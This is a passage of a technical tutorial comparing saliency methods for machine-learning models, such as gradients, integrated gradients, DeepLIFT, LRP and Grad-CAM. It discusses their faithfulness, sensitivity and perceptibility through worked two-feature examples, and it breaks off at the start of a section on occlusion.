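# Choosing among saliency methods: faithfulness, sensitivity and perceptibility

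## What saliency methods are and what is asked of them

A saliency method, or feature-attribution method, is a procedure that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which software usually displays as a heatmap or as coloured text. People use these maps to check what a model relied on when it labelled a scan, answered a prompt or turned down a loan. (Vision researchers also use "saliency map" for a map of where people look in a picture, which is a separate subject.)

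Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave an early example in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they computed "image-specific class saliency maps" for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers have since published dozens of other methods. These often give different scores for the same prediction, and researchers do not agree on how to choose among them. Some would judge methods only by how accurately they represent the model. Others would match a method's attributes to the user's task, and still others would test whether people do the task better with the maps than without.

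### From a prediction to a picture

A saliency method takes a model f and an input x = (x1, ..., xd) with d features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, because each pixel holds three colour values. A classifier normally computes a score for every class, so the user also has to pick a target label, the output whose score the map will explain. For a chest radiograph that might be "pneumonia", and f then stands for the pneumonia score alone. The method returns an attribution vector φ = (φ1, ..., φd) with one number per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses φi for the signed contribution of feature i, which is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

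Many saliency methods measure how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for photographs. The attributions then divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′), and a method has the property of completeness if its attributions always sum to exactly that difference.

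The choice of baseline can change the scores greatly. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed and both play the same role, so integrated gradients (explained in the next section) gives each of them 1/2. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so it gets the whole 1. Both results are correct, because they measure changes from different baselines. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They used an all-black image for handwritten digits, where black is the background, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. Black would be a poor choice for an X-ray in which black pixels mark a fracture, because those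 pixels equal their baseline values and a method that scores differences from the baseline would give them zero.

Turning the vector into a picture takes several more steps, each of which loses information. Simonyan and colleagues arranged the numbers to match the image's pixels, dropped their signs, and kept only the largest of the three values at each pixel. For the photograph above, that leaves 50,176 of the 150,528 scores. Software then commonly rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. A few pixels often score far above the rest, which may make the map almost entirely black, so *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends capping scores at the 99th percentile. The cap makes the top one per cent of pixels look the same.

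For text, a saliency heatmap colours the background of each token (a word or part of one) according to its score. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at Google that can also add up token scores over words, sentences or paragraphs, which makes a long prompt easier to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a newer tool that has the same kind of display and uses a second model to write a commentary on the heatmap.

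### Who uses the maps

Developers use saliency maps to find faults. Tenney and colleagues describe a developer who is building a feature that recommends dishes, using a prompt with three worked examples for the language model to imitate. A test guest likes cheese and cannot eat eggs. The model writes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs but is worth trying anyway. The developer selects the recommendation as the target, and the tool colours the prompt. One of the darkest lines belongs to an example about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions, and the next line wrongly tells that person to try the soup. The developer corrects what looks like a copying mistake and runs the test again. The tool's makers wrote this case as an illustration, and it does not measure how often such a search succeeds. They concede that most of these methods are heuristics that do not causally predict a model's behaviour.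 A heuristic may be enough for a developer, who can change the prompt and see what happens.

A clinician usually cannot experiment in this way and has to judge the output as it stands. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, researchers overlaid radiographs of the arm and hand with maps that showed in white the regions that contributed most to the model's abnormality score. Participants could then judge whether the model's finding came from the appropriate area or from an irrelevant part of the image. In the reader study reported in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care physicians looked for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest radiographs. They recorded a first assessment unaided, then saw the same image with the software's heatmaps and recorded a final diagnosis.

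When a lender uses a saliency method, the output may not be a picture. US law requires a creditor that rejects an applicant to disclose its reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* cites the 1976 legislative history, which gives short residence in the area and a recent change of employment as examples of such reasons. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how one lending company gets these reasons from a complex model by computing SHAP values, the output of a saliency method, for each declined applicant.

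*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the general form of the calculation. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant who passed, divides the gap between their scores among the applicant's characteristics, and treats the characteristic with the largest share as the leading candidate reason. If 35 points of a 60-point gap go to a recent job change, 20 to existing debt and 5 to short residence, the letter would list the job change first. The reference applicant is the baseline, and a different one could change which reason comes first.

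### What people ask of a map

Faithfulness is the extent to which a saliency map accurately represents the model's behaviour. If the lender's denial was actually based on a protected characteristic such as race, but the letter cites the job change, the explanation is unfaithful and defeats one purpose of the law. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts that legislators expected creditors to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions.

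Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is agreement between the map and what a person would call important. If a pneumonia model relies on a tag printed in the corner of one hospital's radiographs, a faithful map marks the tag. A map that marked the lungs instead would look plausible to a radiologist but hide the fault. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a model's errors are hard to separate from those of the method that explains it, so a user who sees an odd map cannot tell from the map alone which is at fault.

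From here on, sensitivity means that the map changes when the input, the target label or the model changes in a way that matters, and stays the same otherwise. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) treats sensitivity to the input, the label and the model as separate attributes, and the people interviewed for the paper gave an example of each.

- Input sensitivity: a fairness researcher inverts a sensitive attribute in a record, such as race or age, and checks whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the map should give that attribute importance. A map that leaves it unmarked could lead the researcher to trust a discriminatory model.
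- Label sensitivity: a computational biologist has a model that predicts how well an antibody binds to several target molecules, and compares the maps of one antibody for different targets. If the method returns much the same map whatever the label, the comparison is worthless.
- Model sensitivity: a machine-learning researcher compares maps from successive stages of training. Replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers is an extreme version of the same comparison, and the map ought to change then too.

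Perceptibility concerns how people see the map. It covers minimality, which is how few unnecessary features the map marks as important, and perceptual correspondence, which is how well what a viewer sees matches the underlying scores. How much minimality is desirable depends on the input. Hundreds of marked positions in a long protein sequence may obscure the signal, but someone studying a sequence of nine amino acids may want to see every one that had an influence. Perceptual correspondence can fail in the coloured prompts of Tenney and colleagues, where a long sentence looks more important than a short one with the same score because it covers more of the screen. They did not find this a major problem in their own cases, though they call that evidence anecdotal.

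The literature uses "sensitivity" in at least three ways. Besides responsiveness to changes that matter, it names an axiom, called the "sensitivity axiom" throughout this report. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1 and only x can have caused it, so a method that gives x zero attribution violates the axiom.

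Elsewhere "sensitivity" means a defect. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the furthest that the map Φ moves when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here a low value is good, because users want stability. But a map that never changes scores a perfect 0 and is useless, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-feature example, a method that gives x a zero at every input near 2 is perfectly stable there but still breaks the sensitivity axiom. This third use also has variants. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such properties, lists separate measures for random changes to the input, adversarial changes, changes to one attribute or group of attributes, and changes to the model. Calling a method "highly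 sensitive" can therefore be praise or criticism, depending on the definition.

### One number per feature

No method can satisfy all of these demands and end the need to choose, because a saliency map has only d numbers, one for each input feature. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that this is too few even for a linear model, f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + b, which has d weights and the constant b. A map of the weights leaves out b, so two models with different outputs can have the same map. The omission matters more in a deep network, where every unit has its own constant and these constants can't all be combined into a single number.

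A saliency map generally cannot meet every demand made of it, and reasonable people can differ over which to drop. Take f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 at the input (1, 10), with the baseline (0, 0). A small change in x1 moves the output three times as far as the same change in x2, but x1 contributes only 3 of the total output of 13, while x2 contributes 10. A map of influence therefore ranks x1 first and a map of contributions ranks x2 first, and both are correct. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a general version of this conflict for piecewise linear models. They show that, in general, no saliency map can both stay the same throughout a region where the model follows one linear rule and preserve enough information to recover the output from the map and the input.

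Groups of features raise a further difficulty. A model can still recognise a bicycle in a photograph with any single pixel missing, but losing every pixel in a wheel makes the task much harder. Scores for individual pixels cannot show both that each pixel is unimportant on its own and that the wheel is important. Boggust and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are abstractions, which must preserve some information about the model and omit the rest. A full list of the model's weights would omit nothing, but few people could use it.

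A small example brings the difficulty down to two features, and later sections will return to it. Let

f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1)

so that the model adds its two features and caps the sum at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this kind, whose output levels off once the sum of its two inputs passes 1. The input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). There are only four combinations of input and baseline values to consider:

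| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Either feature alone would have been enough to raise it, so setting just one of them back to 0 changes nothing. A lender could face the same situation with a credit file that has two faults, each sufficient for a refusal, and would still have to tell the applicant the principal reasons. The calculations in the next two sections will show that whether x1 or x2 mattered, and how much of the rise belongs to each, depends on the method, even though the function is completely known and has only two inputs.

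## Methods that use gradients and internal activations

The two-feature model from the last section, min(x1 + x2, 1), is also a very small neural network:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At the input (2, 1), the number entering the ReLU is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0 and f equals 1. The methods in this section calculate scores from quantities inside such a network, mainly its derivatives and its activations (the numbers its units output). They differ in how they handle a unit like this one, whose output stays at 0 when the input changes slightly.

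### The gradient at the input

The simplest method, the vanilla gradient, scores each feature by the derivative of the output:

φi = ∂f/∂xi

In a linear model this derivative is the feature's weight. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that, close to the input, it is well approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient. It starts at the target label's score and works back through the layers to the pixels, using the chain rule to multiply derivatives. One backward pass gives the whole map. If a pixel's score in the map is 0.3, raising the pixel by a small amount δ would raise the class score by about 0.3δ.

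Such maps contain some information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps and the image's colours to draw boxes around objects, and entered the results in a 2013 contest. Their network, which had never trained on object locations, failed on 46.4 per cent of images with five guesses allowed for each. The winner, which had trained on locations, failed on 29.9 per cent.

The user has no parameters to set, but still has to decide whether to keep the gradients' signs or take absolute values. *SmoothGrad* recommends keeping the signs for white digits on a black background, where a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. In photographs, the sign depends on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, so a ball gets negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. Absolute values gave clearer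 pictures for photographs.

At (2, 1) in the two-feature example, a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). This is called saturation. A feature has already had a large effect, but the output has levelled off and no longer responds to it. The zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't show what raised the output from 0 to 1.

Saturation can also come from the choice of output. Classifiers usually convert their class scores into probabilities, and with two classes the derivative of a probability p with respect to its score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so gradients of the probability nearly vanish for the most confident predictions. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores for a different reason. A class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

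Input times gradient multiplies the two quantities in its name:

φi = xi · ∂f/∂xi

In a linear model, gradient × input equals wi · xi, the amount that feature i adds to the output, so the score is meant to measure a contribution rather than a rate of change. It doesn't fix saturation, because the score is still 0 wherever the gradient is 0. It can also be too large. For example, ReLU(x − 10) stays at 0 until x passes 10. At x = 9.9 the score is 0, and at x = 10.1 it jumps to 10.1, although the output is only 0.1. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the method in effect assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the constant, which saliency maps don't show.

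Multiplying the gradients by the input makes saliency maps for images look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. If the software encodes black as 0, black pixels always score 0, just as they do against a black baseline.

### Averaging over noise

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* offers an explanation, with some evidence: derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. The method of the same name therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

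φi = (1/n) Σk ∂f/∂xi (x + εk), with each εk drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

The user sets the noise level, σ, and the number of noisy copies, n. In the original trials, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These results were judged by eye on one image network and one digit network, and the best noise level varied with the image. Two runs can differ slightly because the noise is random.

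Sarpong and Commey show that the average gradient over the noisy copies is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the mean of f over those copies. A score is therefore still a rate of change, but of the blurred model rather than f. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. If a pixel's gradients are +5 and −5 in two copies, the signed average is 0, but averaging their absolute values gives 5.

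In the two-feature example, noise helps only when it pushes the sum of the features from 3 to below 1, where the gradient is (1, 1). With σ = 0.2 this happens in fewer than one in a billion samples, so the map effectively stays at (0, 0). With σ = 1 it happens in about 8 per cent of samples, and the scores are roughly (0.08, 0.08). Strong noise thus gets past saturation, but the map then describes inputs further from the original. Some of those inputs are not valid images, because noise pushes a pure white pixel beyond white in half of all copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains after smoothing to such out-of-range samples, up to 12.62 per cent of it in one experiment.

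### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, sharpened the maps by changing the backward pass itself. Let z be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and g the gradient that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes g on if z is positive. An older technique, deconvolution, ignores z and passes g on if g is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

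passed back = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

A pixel therefore shows up only if a path of active ReLUs connects it to the target. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), every partial derivative along that path must also be positive. The map marks pixels that support the features the network detected, omits all evidence against the target, and contains many more zeros than a gradient map. The method requires a ReLU network whose backward pass the user can alter, but there is nothing to tune.

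Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient, and the two-feature example shows what this can lead to. In the network above, the ReLU is inactive at (2, 1), so guided backpropagation gives (0, 0). The following network has the same output for all non-negative inputs:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Here both ReLUs are active at (2, 1), and the first receives a gradient of +1 and the second −1. Ordinary backpropagation adds the two and again gets 0 for each feature. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives (1, 1), so the scores have changed although the model's behaviour has not. Worse, its maps for trained image networks looked much the same after researchers replaced the weights with random numbers (discussed in a later section).

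### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the input cannot show what happened before the output levelled off. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

φi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. A computer replaces the integral with a sum, in four steps:

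1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Generate m evenly spaced inputs between the baseline and the real input. With a black baseline these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Calculate the gradient at each one and take the average.
4. Multiply each feature's average by the distance that the feature travelled, xi − x′i.

A score is the part of the rise from f(x′) to f(x) that came in through feature i while all the features moved together. For the two-feature example with the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, α), where the features sum to 3α. The sum reaches the cap of 1 at α = 1/3. Both derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so both integrals equal 1/3:

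φ1 = (2 − 0) × 1/3 = 2/3

φ2 = (1 − 0) × 1/3 = 1/3

The scores add up to 1, the full increase in the output. They come entirely from the first third of the line, where x1 grows twice as fast as x2.

Completeness lets the user check the arithmetic by summing the scores. With m = 5 steps, only one sampled point (α = 0.2) lies before the cap, and the scores are (0.4, 0.2). They sum to 0.6, so 40 per cent of the rise is missing. With 50 steps, the scores are (0.64, 0.32) and sum to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the rise on most of their networks, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

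The choice of baseline has no such check. Any baseline gives scores that add up correctly, but to a different total and in different proportions:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Fraction of the line before the cap | Scores for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/5 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

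The baseline sets how far each feature moves, which is why x2 gets as much credit as x1 when x2 starts from −1. It also sets where the line runs. If the line starts at (1, 0), the output stays at its cap along the whole line, so saturation returns and neither feature gets any credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is close to zero. A score near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that the model's score for "elephant" falls to zero. Using the altered photograph as the baseline for an elephant picture would leave traces of the microscope in the map. Expected gradients averages the attribution scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, so the user picks a set of examples instead of a single reference.

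The straight line is also a choice. If x1 moved all the way first and x2 followed, x1 would get the whole attribution of 1 and x2 would get none. Points on the line may also be off-distribution inputs, where training did not constrain the model's gradients. Guided integrated gradients (unrelated to guided backpropagation) instead adapts its path to the gradients along the way, and blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it step by step. The case for the straight line rests on axioms discussed in a later section. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method within a class of methods.

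The sums have practical uses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs for −3 per cent. In a related network, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to discover a design fault that made the network treat all atoms of the same type and with the same kinds of bond alike.

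XRAI turns integrated gradients from a map of pixels into a map of regions. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, a segmentation procedure first divides the picture into areas of similar appearance. Each region's score is then the sum of its pixels' attributions divided by its area:

score of region r = (Σ φi over the pixels i in r) / (number of pixels in r)

XRAI scores each region by its average attribution per pixel. A region of 100 pixels whose attributions sum to 5 scores 0.05, and a region of 20 pixels whose attributions sum to 3 scores 0.15, so the smaller region ranks higher. XRAI makes the map easier to read but doesn't change the underlying attributions, so it still has the baseline problem. It also depends on the segmentation. If the segmentation misses an object's outline, the object will share a score with its background.

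### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, but it takes one large step where integrated gradients takes many small ones. It runs the network on both and records how far every unit's value moved. For a unit that turns z into h, the rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of the two changes, the multiplier:

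m = Δh / Δz

For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. The backward pass multiplies the multipliers together across layers, as it would derivatives, and the product M for feature i gives its score, φi = M × (xi − x′i). *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the same calculation as implemented in the innsight software package.

In the two-feature example, the number entering the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −2 at the input, so Δz = −3. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so Δh = −1 and m = 1/3, whereas the ordinary derivative at the input is 0. Each feature enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the network subtracts the ReLU's output, which adds another factor of −1. Both features therefore have M = (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and their scores are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, the same as for integrated gradients.

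A score again means a share of the change from the baseline, but the two methods need not agree on how to share it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks with identical outputs for every input:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g. DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. This difference contradicts Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods, which lists the rescale rule as unaffected by such rewiring.

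The rescale rule can also miss inputs that cancel each other out. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a − b), the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is a = 3 and b = 4. The output is 0 in both cases, so m = 0 and neither input gets any credit. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats upward and downward pushes separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. Alone, a would raise the output by 3. Once b has lowered the sum to −4, a adds nothing. Its score is therefore 1.5, and by the same reasoning b gets −1.5. The map then shows two strong influences that cancelled out. In the two-feature example, both features push the same way, so RevealCancel changes nothing.

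Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without an explicit baseline. It starts with the output f(x), which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and hands this back one layer at a time. If unit i sends the amount zij = ai · wij to unit j (its activation times the connecting weight), it gets back a proportional share of j's relevance:

Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) · Rj

A feature's score is the part of the output that this procedure traces back to it. The basic rule keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. The difficulty is deciding whether constants inside the network should receive a share. In the second version of the example network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the hidden units have the values 3 and 2. The output is 3 − 2 = 1, so the first unit gets relevance 3 and the second gets −2. The first unit passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. The second unit's inputs are x1, x2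 and the constant −1. If the constant receives a share, the second unit passes −2 to x1, −1 to x2 and +1 to the constant, so both features have a total score of 0. If only the features receive shares, the second unit passes them −4/3 and −2/3, and their total scores are 2/3 and 1/3.

The first of these conventions makes LRP equal to input times gradient, which explains the zeros. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, proves this for networks whose units are all piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. A user who knows only that a map comes from LRP therefore can't tell whether it overcomes saturation.

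Division also causes a problem when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs send 5 and −4.99 to a unit, the denominator is 0.01, and they receive 500 times and −499 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance then drops out of the total. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have represented models more faithfully than any single rule.

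### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors, or filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A¹, A², ... of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and combines them:

αk = the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all cells of the grid

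map = ReLU(Σk αk Aᵏ)

Suppose the layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The gradients of the target label's score average 0.5 over the first map and −0.5 over the second, and these averages become the maps' weights.

| Cell | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | 0.5 A¹ − 0.5 A² | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
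| Bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 112 by 112. The map marks the right half, most strongly at the top. A high score means the cell contains patterns that, on average over the whole image, raise the target label's score. The cell scores do not add up to the output, and evidence against the label disappears because the method sets negative values to 0.

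Real grids are only slightly finer than this. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of that size, so the map has 49 numbers, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software smooths the boundaries between cells, which produces soft blobs but adds no detail. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its filters respond to simpler patterns such as edges and textures.

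Averaging the gradients also loses information. The brightest cell in the example is the top right, where A¹ is 3, but the gradient for A¹ there is 0, so a small change to that activation would not affect the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient without averaging. This gives 1 × 1.4 + 2 × (−0.2) = 1 for the top left cell and 3 × 0 + 0 × (−0.8) = 0 for the top right. The peak moves to a cell that Grad-CAM left blank. Another variant, Score-CAM, uses no gradients. It weights each feature map by the model's class score for the image masked by that map, which takes one run of the model per feature map.

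The methods also differ in what they require of the user. Several entries in the comparison below come from Sarpong and Commey and from Boggust and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs from the model | What the user must choose | Backward passes per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Derivatives | Nothing | 1 |
| Input times gradient | Derivatives | Nothing, but zero acts as the baseline | 1 |
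| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | Noise level, number of copies | About 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLUs and control of the backward pass | Nothing | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | Baseline, number of steps | 20 to 300 |
| XRAI | Derivatives, image input | As for integrated gradients, plus a segmentation procedure | As for integrated gradients |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations of every layer | Baseline, rule for non-linear units | 1, after an extra forward run on the baseline |
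| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | Rule for each layer, treatment of constants | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer's activations and gradients | Layer | 1 |

### What changed with transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods on image networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have different inputs, outputs and internal operations, and each difference required an adjustment to the methods.

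Text is not continuous, so a word can't be raised by a small amount δ. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and gradient methods treat those numbers as the input. This gives a score for each number, and the user has to combine them into one score per token. Suppose an embedding is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and its gradient is (3, 1, 4). Input times gradient gives 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5. This score has a sign, and it is small because the terms partly cancel. The length of the gradient vector is about 5.1, which has no sign and leaves out the embedding. Two tools could colour the same prompt quite differently because of this choice alone.

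Integrated gradients needs a baseline embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues used all zeros. No actual word has this embedding, so it is an off-distribution input. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents unimportance.

A language model produces a new output for every token it writes. A reply of 100 tokens therefore has 100 possible targets, each with its own saliency map, unless the user adds up their scores first. The target can also be the difference between two scores. To learn why a model wrote "Paris" and not "London", a user can explain the score for "Paris" minus the score for "London". The subtraction cancels out anything that raised both scores equally.

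For each position in the text, an attention layer gives the tokens weights that sum to 1 and mixes their information in those proportions. The weights alone do not show what the model relied on, even though they can be displayed as a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey describes work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly identical predictions. Other researchers reply that attention can still be one plausible explanation among several, and should be tested as such.

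The survey names two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout follows the weights through all the layers. A transformer also carries each position's information past the attention layer unchanged, and rollout allows for this by averaging every attention matrix A with the identity matrix I before multiplying the layers together:

rollout = product over all layers of (A + I)/2

For example, suppose a prompt has two tokens and the first position can draw only on itself. The second position gives the first token 0.6 of its attention in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. Averaging with the identity halves these to 0.3 and 0.1, so after both layers the first token's share at the second position is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The user only has to choose how to combine the several sets of weights that each layer normally has. But the formula contains no target label, so the scores at that position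 are the same whichever next word the user wants to explain. It also omits the layers between the attention layers, which transform the information too.

Transformer relevance propagation, the survey's other standard method, extends LRP and starts from a chosen output. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a weight and the information it scales. Older LRP rules were designed for fixed weights and did not cover this case. If the weight is 0.5 and the information has the value 4, their product is 2. Input times gradient assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the information, for a total of 4, twice the product. One remedy is to give each factor half of the product's relevance. With rules of this kind for its attention layers, the transformer version again preserves the total relevance from layer to layer.

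Some older saliency methods are easier to apply to transformers than others. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only derivatives, so they work once the user has decided how to handle embeddings and the baseline. DeepLIFT needs a rule for every new operation, and Sarpong and Commey warn that it no longer closely matches integrated gradients when attention is present, as it does in simpler networks. Guided backpropagation relies on the clear on and off states of ReLUs, which many transformers replace with smoother functions. Grad-CAM needs activations arranged in a spatial grid. A vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches has 196 patch tokens, which users can arrange in a 14-by-14 grid to apply Grad-CAM, though the resulting map is still coarse.

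None of these adaptations helps a user who cannot access the model's gradients or activations. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who works with proprietary models through web pages that accept data and return predictions. Such a user can only change the input and see what the model predicts.

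## Methods that change the input and observe the output

Occlusion, RISE, LIME, SHAP and sufficient input subsets (SIS) run the model on copies of the input that lack some of the features. All five are model-agnostic, so the biologist who accesses models through web pages can use them. They also work on models without gradients, such as decision trees. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 such methods, including SHAP and LIME, by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores.

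A mask records which features stay. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest go back to the baseline. In this notation, the four outputs of the two-feature example, min(x1 + x2, 1), are:

v(none) = 0, v(x1) = 1, v(x2) = 1, v(x1, x2) = 1

The five methods combine these four numbers in different ways.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part p of the input at a time and scores it by the drop in the output:

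φp = f(x) − f(x without p)

These methods change part of the input, such as a word, a table column or a patch of an image, and observe the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

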